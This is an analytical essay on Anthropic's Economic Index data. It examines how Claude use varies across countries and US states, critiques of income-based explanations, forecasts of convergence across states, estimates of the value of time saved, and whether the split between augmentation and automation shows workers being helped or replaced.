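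Nearly a fifth of the February conversations have no country in the public data. Fan and Nguyen attribute 181,586 of these to countries below the 200-conversation threshold, but that would take more than 900 such countries. VPN and hosting traffic is a more likely source. If so, the AUI is too low for countries where many people use VPNs.

### Homework in poorer countries, personal use in richer ones

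People around the world use Claude mainly for work, but coursework makes up a larger share of conversations in poorer countries and personal use a larger share in richer ones. Indonesia had the highest share of coursework, while Brazil and the Balkans had the highest shares of work. Microsoft has found a similar pattern for AI use in general.

Anthropic suggests several reasons for these differences. Casual uses may come later in adoption, as it sees among individual users. Homework may also fit the limits of a free account better than software engineering does. People in richer countries may have more free time and steadier internet access. Age could matter too, since poorer countries tend to have younger populations and so more students.

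People in high-use countries also collaborate with Claude more. They hand over fewer whole tasks, leave Claude fewer decisions and bring shorter tasks. The mix of tasks doesn't fully explain this, because Anthropic had earlier found more automation in lower-income countries even after adjusting for that mix. Message limits on free accounts may be part of the reason, since they make a long back-and-forth harder, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

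In the 2026 survey, Claude users estimated what share of their work AI could do. The estimates were about 10 percentage points lower in high-income countries than elsewhere. Anthropic thinks AI may be able to replace more of people's daily work in poorer countries. That is possible, but Claude users there are often technical early adopters, so their estimates are weak evidence about the typical worker.

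### Prompts and replies

In countries where people write prompts that take more schooling to understand, Claude's replies also take more schooling to understand. The correlation was 0.925 across 117 countries and almost the same across US states. Anthropic infers that how people prompt Claude determines how effective it can be. Countries with more education might then gain more from AI even if everyone had equal access to it.

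The correlation is weaker evidence for this than its size suggests, because the subject of a conversation affects both the question and the answer. For example, a question about contract law and its answer will both contain legal terms. A country whose users include many lawyers would therefore score high on both measures, even if Claude helped everyone equally well.

A reply that is harder to read is also not necessarily better. A farmer who asks a simple question about fertiliser probably wants a simple answer. To show that prompting skill matters, Anthropic would need to compare replies to the same request written in different ways. Its success ratings don't support that claim, since they were lower in countries with more demanding prompts.

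The June 2026 edition found that replies took about one more year of schooling to understand than prompts. In November, the two averages had been equal, though the June figures also include sessions in Cowork. The gap depended on what people asked for:

| Output | Extra schooling needed to understand the reply |
|---|---|
| Images and graphics | 2.6 years |
| Games | 1.9 years |
| Apps and websites | 1.7 years |
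| Emails | 0.3 years |
| Academic papers | 0.0 years |
| Blog posts | −0.1 years |

The sophistication of prompts and replies still rose together across conversations, with a correlation of 0.87, so the link isn't just a product of averaging over whole countries. But people who describe a game or a website in plain words get something more sophisticated back. Anthropic notes that part of this gap may be style, because people type short, informal prompts and Claude answers in polished prose.

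### How a conditional remark became a headline

The January report found no sign that the gap between high-use and low-use countries was narrowing or widening. It doesn't estimate how AI will affect incomes in different countries. Its closest thing to a warning about inequality is the suggestion that countries with more educated populations may be better placed to benefit.

Anthropic had given a stronger warning in September 2025, writing that if productivity gains are larger where people use AI more, the benefits may concentrate in rich regions and reverse the progress poorer regions have made in catching up in recent decades (Axios, *Anthropic data shows uneven AI adoption*, 2025). It also compared AI with electrification and the combustion engine, which brought enormous growth but also a wide gap in living standards.

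Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, made a similar point to the Financial Times in January. If the productivity gains appear in places that adopt AI early, he said, "you could see a divergence in living standards". The story, by Hammond, Criddle and Murray, ran under the headline *Rich countries’ greater use of AI risks deepening inequality, Anthropic warns*. The word "risks" keeps some of the uncertainty, but the headline omits the condition that AI must first raise productivity. It conveys McCrory's concern reasonably well but is a poor summary of the data.

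Other outlets misreported the findings. According to The Hans India's *Anthropic Warns AI Boom Could Deepen Global Inequality as It Enters India*, people in lower-income countries depend heavily on free versions of Claude and mainly use it for education. The January report mentions free accounts only as a possible explanation, and it found that work was the main use worldwide. Asia Business Daily reported that better-educated users got larger productivity gains. Anthropic estimated larger time savings for prompts that take more schooling to read, but it didn't measure users' education.

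Asia Business Daily also quotes McCrory as saying that market forces alone may not raise adoption enough. This is a view about policy that can't be tested with the usage data.

### Strauss's critique

Ilan Strauss of the AI Disclosures Project objected to both the headline and the analysis behind it. The critique, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), appeared on 21 January on Rogue Scholar, an archive of research blogs.

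Strauss argues that Claude is only part of the AI market, so low Claude use in a country may only mean that people there prefer ChatGPT or a local product. In *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (2026), Strauss finds that Israel uses Claude about three times as much as its wealth would predict, while the Gulf states use it less than predicted. Yet Microsoft (2026) ranks the United Arab Emirates first in the world for AI use, at 70.1 percent of the working-age population in early 2026. A Gulf state's low score on the AUI is therefore weak evidence that people there don't use AI.

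Strauss also argues that chat is a poor guide to business use. Anthropic's country figures cover only Claude.ai, where work makes up a much smaller share of use than on the API. Strauss adds that new technology mostly raises a country's productivity through investment by firms. Even good data on business use would not support the headline without an estimate of how much that use raises output in each country.

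The statistical part of the critique concerns Anthropic's claim that income explains differences in use well. Strauss split the countries into three equal groups by income and fitted a separate line to each:

| Countries | Extra use for 1% more GDP per person | Variation in use that income explains |
|---|---|---|
| All, August 2025 | 0.69% | 71% |
| All, November 2025, with the Seychelles | 0.71% | 56% |
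| Low-income, November | 0.85% | 37% |
| Middle-income, November, without the Seychelles | 0.44% | 17% |
| High-income, November | 0.67% | 33% |

Strauss concludes that income is a weak predictor of Claude use among middle-income countries. At a slope of 0.44, a country twice as rich would have only 1.36 times the use, and 83 percent of the variation would have other causes. These could include education, knowledge of English, internet access, regulation and competition from ChatGPT.

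But splitting the countries by income almost automatically makes income look less important, because incomes vary less within each group. Income can explain much of the gap between Tanzania and Denmark even if it explains little of the gap between Brazil and Poland. Strauss's own figures for all countries, 56 and 71 percent, support Anthropic's claim at the global level.

The estimate for middle-income countries is also imprecise. It is based on 37 countries, and its margin of error runs from about 0.1 to 0.8, which includes the global figure of 0.7. Strauss's further claim that these countries use Claude "beyond what their income predicts" doesn't follow from a flatter line, because the slope measures how much use rises with income within the group, not whether the group as a whole uses Claude more than the global pattern predicts.

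The group also contains fewer people than Strauss implies, because the data leave out China and the split puts India and Indonesia in the low-income group.

### The Seychelles and the growth figures

Measured use per person in the Seychelles was many times higher than in comparable countries. According to the notes to the January report, Anthropic excluded the country from all geographic analyses. Strauss worked from the public files, which evidently still contain it, and writes that Anthropic should have removed it. That is wrong about Anthropic's stated method, but it is a useful warning to anyone who downloads the data. Keeping the Seychelles in probably explains why income accounts for less of the variation in Strauss's November figures than in those for August.

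Strauss also questions Anthropic's finding that the gaps between countries were stable. Excluding the Seychelles, median growth in Claude use between August and November 2025 was 26 percent in high-income countries, 14 percent in middle-income countries and 22 percent in low-income countries. Anthropic's overall measure of concentration may not show such differences over three months, but if these rates continued for a year, use in high-income countries would grow 49 percent relative to use in middle-income countries and 14 percent relative to use in low-income ones.

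These figures describe changes in a country's share of use, not in its total use. Growth also doesn't consistently rise with income, since the poorest countries' shares grew faster than those of the middle group. Strauss treats the growth figures as a sign of potential inequality, but elsewhere takes the middle-income slope as a reason to expect countries to converge.

The next edition gave the first view some support. According to Anthropic, the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounted for 48 percent of population-adjusted use by February 2026, up from 45 percent. This measure adds up each country's use per person, so Denmark counts as much as India. The Gini coefficient, which is 0 when use is equal everywhere and rises with inequality, also increased, while US states continued to become more alike in their use.

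The change is small, and the winter break in some countries may have contributed to it by reducing coursework, which makes up a larger share of use in poorer countries. Anthropic's larger worry is that people may get better at using AI with practice. Early adopters could then extend their lead, but only if long-term users' higher success rate comes from learning.

### What the time saved is worth in each country

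Fan and Nguyen's IMF working paper estimates the monetary value of the time that AI saves. For each task, they multiply an estimated number of AI conversations by the hours Claude is thought to save per conversation and by the local wage for that occupation. Modifying existing software, for example, accounts for about 34 million conversations a week. At 3.24 hours saved per conversation and a US wage of $50.89 an hour, the time saved is worth $293 billion a year.

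Using local wages, the total for 86 countries is $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 percent of their combined GDP. High-income countries receive 96 percent of it:

| Countries | Value of time saved, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| High-income | 4.2% |
| Middle-income | about 0.6% |
| Low-income | 0.1% |

The 96 percent results partly from valuing time at local wages, so an hour saved in Kampala counts for much less than an hour saved in Zurich. The paper's figures imply that high-income countries produce a little under four fifths of the sample's GDP, so they would receive most of the value even if AI saved the same share of GDP everywhere. The shares of GDP in the table are a better guide to unequal use.

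The dollar total depends on rough guesses about how much people use AI. Fan and Nguyen start from an outside estimate of 18.9 million monthly Claude users. They assume half of these users are active each day and have three conversations each, which gives about 200 million conversations a week. They then assume Claude has a quarter of the market, which brings the total for all AI services to 800 million a week. Other plausible assumptions move the result from $1.6 trillion to $6.1 trillion.

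The quarter is their estimate of Claude's share of professional use, since Claude has only 3 to 4 percent of consumer chatbot traffic. But most Claude.ai conversations in February were personal or coursework, and the calculation values the time saved in those at professional wages too. If it counted only the 46 percent that were for work, and the time saved in them was of average value, the total would fall to about $1.2 trillion. The calculation also relies on Claude's own estimates of time saved, which are much larger than the savings in randomised trials.

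On the other hand, the total excludes business use through the API, which Fan and Nguyen separately value at roughly $1.14 trillion a year for Anthropic alone. They call their main figure indicative. It values freed time regardless of how people use it, and leaves out job losses and the cost of AI.

### Who gains within each country

To see which workers benefit, Fan and Nguyen built an AI concentration index. It ranks a country's occupations by pay and compares each occupation's share of the time AI saves with its share of employment. The index runs from −1 to 1. It is positive when the savings go disproportionately to better-paid occupations and zero when they are spread in proportion to employment. For example, if three equally large occupations, ordered from lowest to highest paid, receive 10, 20 and 70 percent of the savings, the index is 0.4.

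The US scored 0.49 in February, Kenya 0.78, India 0.84 and Tanzania 0.98. Fan and Nguyen conclude that gains are spread fairly broadly in rich countries but go almost entirely to a small professional class in developing ones.

The second half of this is more convincing than the first. Professionals make up 23 percent of US workers and receive 84 percent of the time savings. When US workers are ranked by pay, professionals fall between about the 65th and 88th percentiles, below managers. If professionals received all of the savings, the index would be twice the midpoint of that range (0.765) minus one, or about 0.53, which is barely higher than the actual 0.49. The US therefore scores lower than Tanzania mainly because it has many more professionals, not because its shop assistants and drivers use Claude.

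Anthropic's privacy filter may also raise the scores of countries with little use, because its minimum of 15 conversations applies to each task within a country. In a country with 300 conversations, a task must make up 5 percent of use to appear in the public data, and few tasks apart from debugging are that common. The data would then show mostly programming, even if a hundred other people had each asked about something different.

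The index fell in 32 of 108 countries between August and November 2025, and in 53 of 110 over the next three months. Fan and Nguyen take this as a sign that AI is spreading to lower-paid work. Of the 81 countries in their main sample with data for all three periods, 20 showed no change, because every conversation in each country's data belonged to a single occupational group.

They also find that the index falls faster where English is an official language. They attribute this to AI models learning more from laws, textbooks and business documents in English, and so giving better answers about local conditions in those countries. This is plausible, but the difference is only 0.004 points every three months, too small to matter much compared with the gap between India and the US.

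### AI use beyond Claude

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who use any generative AI product, so its figures don't depend on a single chatbot. According to Digital Today, Microsoft starts with anonymous data on its own products and adjusts for each country's population, internet access, and mix of devices and operating systems. The adjustments probably matter most in poor countries, where many people go online only by phone.

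The figures for the second half of 2025 come from Microsoft's *Global AI adoption in 2025*, and those for the second quarter of 2026 from 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026):

| Share of working-age people who use AI | Global North | Global South | Gap | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points | 1.79 |
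| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 points | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points. But the ratio between the two regions has hardly changed, because use is growing at a similar rate in both from very different levels. In the latest quarter, it grew proportionally slightly faster in the South. This is closer to the stable gaps Anthropic reported for November than to poor countries falling steadily behind.

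Microsoft counts the people who use AI, however often they use it, while the AUI counts conversations, so the two can rank countries differently even where everyone uses Claude. The US ranked 21st by Microsoft's measure, at 33 percent, although it leads in total Claude use.

Like Anthropic's report, Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* links AI use to income. It finds that the gap widens sharply below about $20,000 of GDP per person. Countries such as Malawi and Laos, whose main languages have little text for AI to learn from, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access. This supports Strauss's point that income is a proxy for several things that governments and companies could change separately.

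The inequality warning predates the January report. In December 2025, the UN Development Programme (UNDP) published *The Next Great Divergence*, whose title refers to the Industrial Revolution, when some countries grew rich and left others behind. Its main author is Michael Muthukrishna of the London School of Economics (LSE). According to LSE's *New report from UNDP* (2025), the UNDP report warns that AI could deepen global inequality unless governments and others act deliberately.

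The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is more hopeful, arguing that developing countries can benefit from AI without building large models of their own if they adapt it to local languages and needs. It favours low-cost tools that work by text message or voice call on basic phones, and reports that AI already helps with medical screening, weather forecasts for farmers and lesson planning. A farmer who gets a forecast by text message doesn't need to open Claude.ai, so a country could gain a good deal from such tools and still have a very low AUI.

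## How quickly use is evening out across US states

Claude use was evening out across US states in late 2025, while the gaps between countries weren't closing. In January 2026, Anthropic estimated that use per person could be equal across the states in 2 to 5 years, about ten times as fast as important technologies spread in the twentieth century. With three more months of data, it revised the estimate to 5 to 9 years.

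### Which states use Claude most

The top five states accounted for half of all US Claude use in November 2025 but only 38 percent of the working-age population. Use per working-age person in those states was therefore about 1.6 times as high as in the rest of the country.

Individual states differ more. In August 2025, Anthropic found that California had 25.3 percent of US use, but Washington, D.C. had the highest AI Usage Index (AUI), at 3.82. An AUI of 1 means use is in proportion to population. D.C.'s figure is probably too high, because Anthropic locates conversations by IP address and many people who work in D.C. live in Maryland or Virginia. Their use at work counts toward D.C.'s total, but they aren't part of its population.

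Income explained less than half of the variation in use per person between states in August. The share of workers in computer and mathematical occupations explained more, accounting by itself for nearly two thirds of the variation in November. States where this share was 1 percent larger (4.04 percent of workers instead of 4, for example) had 0.36 percent more use per person. At that rate, a state with twice the share would have about 1.3 times the use.

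Use per person also varies with the other jobs in a state. Anthropic compared each state's whole workforce with the mix of occupations in Claude conversations worldwide, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of proportions differ. States whose workforce was closer to that mix had more use per person. For instance, use tends to be higher where many people work in arts and media, and lower where many work in transport.

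### The fall in the Gini coefficient

The Gini coefficient would be 0 if every state had an AUI of 1. Doubling the coefficient gives the average difference between two randomly chosen states, as a share of the average AUI. The coefficient fell from 0.37 in August to 0.32 in November, so the average difference fell from 74 percent of the average AUI to 64 percent.

Anthropic calculates that use would be equal in roughly two years if the coefficient kept falling by 0.05 each quarter. But gaps often close more slowly as they get smaller. If the coefficient instead fell by about 14 percent each quarter, it would take four years to fall by 90 percent.

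### The convergence model

Anthropic's main estimate comes from a model in which the gaps shrink by a constant proportion. Every state moves towards an AUI of 1 according to the formula

AUI this quarter = (AUI last quarter)^β

where β is between 0 and 1. The model measures a state's gap by the logarithm of its AUI, so a state with half the expected use is as far from 1 as a state with twice the expected use. Each quarter, this gap shrinks to β times its previous size. If β is 0.77, a state that starts at 0.5 reaches 0.59 after one quarter and 0.78 after a year.

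In this model the gap never closes completely, so the forecasts are for the time until most of it has closed. Closing 90 percent of it takes ln 0.1 / ln β quarters. For a β of 0.77, that is 8.8 quarters, or 2.2 years. D.C. would then still have an AUI of about 1.14.

To estimate β, Anthropic ran a regression of each state's AUI in November on its AUI in August, both as logarithms. It did this with and without giving larger states more weight, and then again with a correction for random error:

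| Estimate | β | Gap halves in | 90% of the gap closes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, weighted | 0.76 | 8 months | 2.1 years |
| Simple, unweighted | 0.77 | 8 months | 2.2 years |
| Corrected, weighted | 0.86 | 14 months | 3.8 years |
| Corrected, unweighted | 0.89 | 18 months | 4.9 years |
| Benchmark for twentieth-century technologies | 0.99 | 17 years | 57 years |

### Why random error looks like convergence

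Suppose a state's true AUI stays at 0.50, but the August sample happens to include too few of its conversations, so its measured AUI is 0.45. The November measurement will probably be closer to 0.50, and the state will seem to be catching up. A state with too many conversations in the August sample will likewise seem to fall back towards the others.

This can make use appear to be evening out when it isn't. If no state's use had changed, but random error made up a tenth of the measured variation in August, the simple regression would give a β of about 0.9. The states would then appear on course to close 90 percent of the gap in five and a half years.

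Sampling error alone probably can't explain a β as low as 0.77. It would have to make up 23 percent of the variation, which, judging by the Gini coefficient, would mean a typical state's August score was off by about a third. But a state with only 100 conversations, the minimum for Anthropic's August ranking, has a sampling error of about 10 percent, and larger states have less. A few very heavy users in a small state, or a burst of abusive traffic like the one in the Seychelles, could distort scores more than sampling error does.

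Anthropic corrected for such errors with an instrumental variable, a measure that predicts August use but is unrelated to the errors in it. The instrument was how closely a state's workforce matches Claude's overall use. Anthropic used it to predict each state's August AUI, then used the prediction in the regression instead of the measured score. Chance errors in the August sample don't affect employment statistics, so they shouldn't affect the predictions either.

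The corrected estimates are much less precise. Only the unweighted 0.89 differs significantly from 1, and only at the lenient 10 percent level. The 90 percent confidence interval for the weighted 0.86 must therefore run at least from 0.72 to 1, which includes the benchmark of 0.99. Across that interval, convergence could take less than two years or never happen. The range of 2 to 5 years covers Anthropic's central estimates but leaves out the uncertainty around each, and Anthropic acknowledges that convergence could be much slower.

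### Whether the correction is sound

Anthropic defends the instrument by noting that workforce statistics are unrelated to sampling error. But the method is also valid only if a state's workforce affects November use solely through August use. This is doubtful, because people's jobs may also affect how fast their use grows.

The resulting bias could make the estimate of β too high or too low. If better coding models attract more programmers to Claude.ai, use grows faster in states that already use it a lot, which raises the estimate. If coding moves from Claude.ai to the API, as Anthropic found it had by February, those states lose Claude.ai use, which lowers the estimate.

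A rough example suggests that this move explains only a little of the convergence. Suppose half the conversations are about coding in a state with an AUI of 2, and a quarter are in a state with an AUI of 0.5. If coding conversations fell by a tenth in both states and nothing else changed, use would fall by 5 percent in the first and 2.5 percent in the second. That would give a β of about 0.98, well above 0.89.

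The model's assumption that all states converge to the same level of use is harder to defend. If computing jobs account for most of the differences between states and those jobs stay where they are, Virginia may always use Claude more than a state with few programmers. Temporary differences would fade quickly, and convergence would then slow because only the lasting ones remained.

The corrected estimates are consistent with this. They measure how quickly the job-related part of the gap closes, and they imply slower convergence than the simple estimates do. But removing random error would also lower the estimated speed of convergence, so the November data can't distinguish between the two explanations.

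### The February 2026 revision

Use continued to even out across states in the February sample, but the Gini coefficient fell more slowly than before. The ten states with the highest use per person accounted for 38 percent of population-adjusted use, down from 40 percent in November. Population-adjusted use counts D.C. as much as California.

If use were equal across states, ten states would account for just under 20 percent of it. The excess over that share shrank by about a tenth in one quarter. At that rate, 90 percent of the excess would be gone in five to six years, but because the published shares are rounded, it could take anywhere from about 4 to 11 years.

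When Anthropic reran its model, it estimated that use would even out across states in 5 years if large states were given more weight and in 9 years if all states were weighted equally. The difference suggests that small states were converging more slowly.

The new range isn't directly comparable with the old one, which ran from the simple estimates to those corrected for random error. Anthropic mentions the weights in its note on the new range, but not the correction. If both new figures include it, the weighted estimate rose from 3.8 to 5 years and the unweighted one from 4.9 to 9. If neither does, both estimates rose from just over 2 years, the weighted one to 5 and the unweighted one to 9, which is a much sharper slowdown.

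Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which overlapped with the February sample and brought in many first-time users, probably don't explain the slowdown. If they added similar numbers of users per resident in every state, they would have raised use by a larger percentage in low-use states and made the states look more alike.

Slower convergence could mean that states are heading for different levels of use, or that unusual scores in August exaggerated the first quarter's change. Three sampling weeks are too few to tell. The June 2026 edition doesn't revisit the question, so 5 to 9 years appears to be Anthropic's latest estimate.

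### The comparison with older technologies

Anthropic's benchmark comes from research on hiring, *The Diffusion of New Technologies* (Kalyani, Bloom and colleagues, 2024). The researchers identified 1,286 technologies from phrases that were new in US patents, including smartphones, cloud computing and machine learning. They then found 51 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2019 that mentioned these technologies, and tracked how the jobs spread across 917 urban areas.

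The jobs started out highly concentrated and spread slowly. The researchers measured concentration by the coefficient of variation, which would be 0 if every area had its proportional share of the jobs. For the most economically important technologies, it started at 5.58 and fell by 0.068 a year. At that rate, it would take 82 years to reach 0. The estimate was 54 years when the researchers included all the technologies and followed the same ones over time.

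Both figures are extrapolations, since the researchers had little data on technologies older than 30 years. They describe the 82-year projection as "considerably out of sample". They observed concentration fall by about a third over 30 years. With a β of 0.99, the gap in Anthropic's data would shrink by 70 percent in that time. The two measures of concentration differ, but the benchmark seems, if anything, to overstate how quickly the older technologies spread.

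The bigger problem is that the report compares use of a product with hiring. A shop assistant can start using Claude tonight without any employer advertising a job that mentions AI. People across the country presumably had smartphones long before jobs involving them had spread evenly. The spread of smartphone or internet use across states would be a closer comparison.

Kalyani and colleagues' results also suggest that use spreads faster than their overall figure implies. Much of the regional spread came from low-skill jobs that involved using a technology, while jobs in research, development and production stayed near where inventors first developed it. Concentration fell 41 percent faster for low-skill jobs than for high-skill ones. Anthropic measures only use, so its data leave out the research, development and production jobs, which have historically spread most slowly.

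Some of the convergence may also come from people switching from ChatGPT to Claude, which wouldn't spread AI any further. Three months of change isn't enough to show that the trend will continue for years. There is reason to expect AI to spread faster than many earlier technologies, because those needed new equipment, while Claude runs on computers, phones and internet connections that people already have.

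### Gaps within states

Kalyani and colleagues compared urban areas, while Anthropic compares whole states, which can hide large differences within them. Microsoft's *United States AI adoption shows steady growth, but distribution remains uneven* reports that an average of 32.9 percent of working-age people use AI in metropolitan counties, compared with 21.7 percent in counties around smaller towns and 16.2 percent in rural ones.

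Students account for some of the differences. In counties with larger shares of people aged 18 to 24, 28.6 percent use AI, compared with 20.3 percent in other counties. The highest figure in the country is 73.7 percent, in the college town of Williamsburg, Virginia, according to Fortune (2026).

Microsoft's first report on states and counties covers AI products in general, but it can't test Anthropic's forecast because it measures use at only one point in time, which doesn't show whether the gaps are closing. Route Fifty's *Report shows steady, yet uneven, AI adoption across US* (2026) quotes Microsoft's conclusion that AI is spreading fastest in places with young populations, good digital infrastructure and many knowledge workers. If that describes growth as well as current use, the gaps between such places and rural areas may be widening while the state averages for Claude converge. A state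 could reach an AUI of 1 with most of its use still in a few cities and college towns.

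## Whether the data show workers being helped or replaced

On Claude.ai, augmentation (working on a task with Claude) was more common than automation (handing the task over) in January 2025, less common in August, and more common again in November. Several news outlets took the November figures to mean that AI helps workers more than it replaces them. The figures can't show this, because they describe how people use Claude, not how many people employers hire. Studies of jobs and pay are more useful, and several suggest that employers are hiring fewer young people rather than laying off staff.

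### The trend on Claude.ai

| Share of Claude.ai conversations | January 2025 | August 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | 56% | 47% | 52% |
| Automation | 41% | 49% | 45% |
| – directive use | 27% | 39% | 32% |
| – feedback loops | 14% | 10% | 13% |
| Neither | 3% | 4% | 3% |

The figures for feedback loops are what remains of automation after subtracting directive use.

Sources give different figures for the share of conversations classed as augmentation in January 2025. Anthropic's January 2026 report gives 56 percent, while HR Dive's coverage of the first edition gives 57 percent augmentation and 43 percent automation. HR Dive's figures add up to 100, so they evidently leave out conversations that fit neither category. Dividing 56 by the 97 percent that Claude could classify gives almost 58, which is close enough to 57 given the rounding. Some sources give 55 percent,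 which would hardly change the trend. The 56 percent figure is the right one to compare with later editions because it is calculated on the same base as theirs.

Axios and Min reported a five-point fall over the year because they compared November's 52 percent with the older 57 percent. The fall is four points when both percentages are calculated on the same base.

### Why augmentation recovered

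Anthropic suggests that new features in Claude.ai may have encouraged people to collaborate more. Between August and November, Claude gained file creation, memory that lasts between conversations, and Skills, which let users customise how it handles a workflow. This explanation is possible, but the features might equally have had the opposite effect, because someone who can get a finished spreadsheet from Claude might hand over the whole job.

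The switch of grader from Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 may have had only a modest effect, but even that could matter when the shift is only four or five points. The augmentation share rose across many kinds of work, as one would expect if the new model separated augmentation from automation slightly differently. Directive use fell by seven points, but feedback loops, which also count as automation, rose by three, so part of the fall was a shift within automation. Sonnet 4.5 may have given more weight to users' corrections. Regrading the August conversations with Sonnet 4.5 would show how much of the change is real, but Anthropic doesn't report doing this.

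Students returning from summer holidays are a less likely cause, because the rise came mainly from people revising work with Claude (task iteration) rather than asking it for explanations (learning).

Augmentation rose slightly again in February 2026, according to the March edition. New users were joining quickly at the time. They tend to hand over whole tasks more often than experienced users do, which might have lowered augmentation, but they also ask more simple factual questions, which count as learning and therefore as augmentation.

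Anthropic still thinks the long-term trend is towards automation, because the automation share was higher in November than in January 2025. The difference is four points and the grading models were different, so the comparison is weak evidence of a trend in either direction.

### How the press read the figures

The September 2025 report in the same series had produced the opposite headlines. In *Anthropic Report Finds Dire News About AI's Effects on Job Market*, Landymore wrote on the news site Futurism that companies mainly use AI to automate jobs. The article attributed automation to 77 percent of businesses, but the figure was a share of API records. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic Releases Report that Suggests AI Has 'Potential' to Displace Workers* also presented the report as a warning about job losses.

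Automation still made up about three quarters of API records, but in January Axios reported that AI was mostly helping people do their jobs instead of putting them out of work, and Min wrote much the same for Euronews. The tone of the coverage changed largely because reporters quoted the figure for chat instead of the one for the API.

The 52 percent is a share of all conversations on Claude.ai, fewer than half of which were for work, but both outlets also described it as a share of work or of work-related conversations. A conversation in which a student revises an essay with Claude counts as augmentation, though no job is involved.

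Goldman wrote in Fortune that radiologists and therapists may gain time for patients, while data entry workers, IT specialists and travel agents may be left with simpler jobs. These examples come from the exercise in which Anthropic removed Claude's tasks from each occupation, so they describe possible rather than observed changes to jobs.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, was more cautious than most headlines. He told Goldman that "we don't know what's on the horizon" and told Axios that human oversight is more valuable for complex tasks. A quick research summary from Claude, for example, is of little use unless the person who asked for it can judge whether it is right.

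Axios also pointed out that Anthropic has an interest in making its technology look revolutionary, to attract users and investors. But Anthropic sells to employers and deals with governments worried about unemployment, so it also benefits if the data seem to show workers being helped rather than replaced.

### Amodei's forecast

Axios and Euronews contrasted the report with a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In May 2025, he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 percent within one to five years.

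Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*, traces how Amodei's position changed. In January 2026, Amodei described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". In May, Amodei emphasized productivity gains, arguing that if AI does 90 percent of a job, people can spend all their time on the remaining 10 percent and get ten times as much done. In June, Amodei again warned of lasting job losses and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income.

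The May version is reassuring only if demand grows as fast as output per worker. If each worker produces ten times as much but customers want only five times as much, employers need half as many workers.

McCrory argued in a July 2026 essay that AI had not materially raised US unemployment, which stood at 4.2 percent in June, and didn't expect AI to make it noticeably higher a year later. Lichtenberg sees this as in sharp tension with Amodei's warnings, and it does count against the fastest version of the forecast. But Amodei's five-year forecast runs until May 2030. Of the three scenarios Anthropic's economists published in September, only the extreme one puts unemployment in Amodei's range by the start of 2030.

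The usage figures from November 2025 neither support nor contradict Amodei's forecast. They cover one week, six months after he made it, and they don't measure the number of jobs.

### Two readings of the same figures

Other evidence besides the 52 percent also suggests that Claude is helping workers. Claude failed in about a third of the conversations on Claude.ai, so someone had to notice and correct the mistakes. McCrory notes that every occupation in O*NET includes tasks Claude doesn't handle, and that people who know more about a subject succeed more often and recover better when Claude gets something wrong. Automating a task can also help the worker. A lawyer who has Claude translate a letter still has a job, and has more time for clients.

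Those who expect replacement can point to the API, where most use is automated and there may be no employee for Claude to help. An employer can also need fewer people after automating only some of the tasks in a job. If AI takes over a quarter of the work of eight clerks, six can do the rest.

The single-exchange records make the API figures less reliable, but the main difficulty would remain even if Claude had classified every conversation perfectly.

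### Why the split can't decide between them

Ten copywriters at an agency might use Claude to revise their drafts and each produce 25 percent more as a result. All their conversations would count as augmentation, whether or not the agency then needed fewer writers. If clients want 25 percent more copy, the agency keeps all ten. If clients want no more than before, eight writers can do the work, and the agency may not replace the next two who leave.

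*AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) describes a similar case at one of Anthropic's customers, which decided it could do without junior analysts because its executives could query the company's databases themselves with AI. An executive refining such a query over several messages would probably count as augmentation, even though a junior analyst didn't get a job as a result.

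That analyst does not appear in Claude's data. Someone who loses a job and stops using Claude at work doesn't appear either, while colleagues who kept their jobs still do. If the person who lost the job asks Claude to improve a CV, that conversation is counted as augmentation.

Automation doesn't have to reduce employment. If automatic invoicing lets a small firm take on more customers, it may hire more people to serve them. Researchers need data on employment, hiring and pay to tell whether automation has reduced employment in a given case.

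### Employment of young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), the best-known study of this kind, uses the Index and records from ADP, a large US payroll company. It found that in the occupations most exposed to AI, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 13 percent since late 2022 compared with less exposed occupations. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

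Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data to separate occupations where people mostly use Claude to automate tasks from those where they mostly use it to augment their work. The falls in employment were concentrated in the occupations with mostly automated use. The split between automation and augmentation may therefore help predict which occupations are at risk, although the overall share of each can't show whether AI is replacing workers.

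The study accounts for anything that affects a whole firm, such as a drop in sales, but it can't fully rule out causes that affect some jobs within a firm more than others. For example, technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and when interest rates rose they may have cut junior programmers while keeping other staff. The decline also starts in late 2022, when ChatGPT had just come out and few firms could have reorganised around it.

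Massenkoff and McCrory's March 2026 study for Anthropic found no clear rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations, but it did find suggestive evidence that employers had slowed their hiring of younger workers. Hisokawa (2026), in *Anthropic Study Finds No AI Job Losses Yet*, reports that hiring into highly exposed occupations fell by roughly 14 percent for people aged 22 to 25.

Workers most exposed to AI differ from unexposed workers in ways that make their unemployment rates hard to compare. TechInformed, a technology news site, reports that the most exposed quarter of workers earned 47 percent more on average than those with no exposure, and that 17.4 percent of them had graduate degrees, compared with 4.5 percent of the unexposed. A downturn in construction or restaurants could raise unemployment in the unexposed group and hide a similar rise among office workers.

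Unemployment figures by occupation also miss most of the people affected by a hiring slowdown. The US survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so it can't assign a new graduate looking for a first job to any occupation. A graduate who goes back to university or takes a job in a shop isn't counted as unemployed. McCrory's finding in July that unemployment hadn't risen in exposed occupations is therefore compatible with a worse job market for beginners, as McCrory acknowledges.

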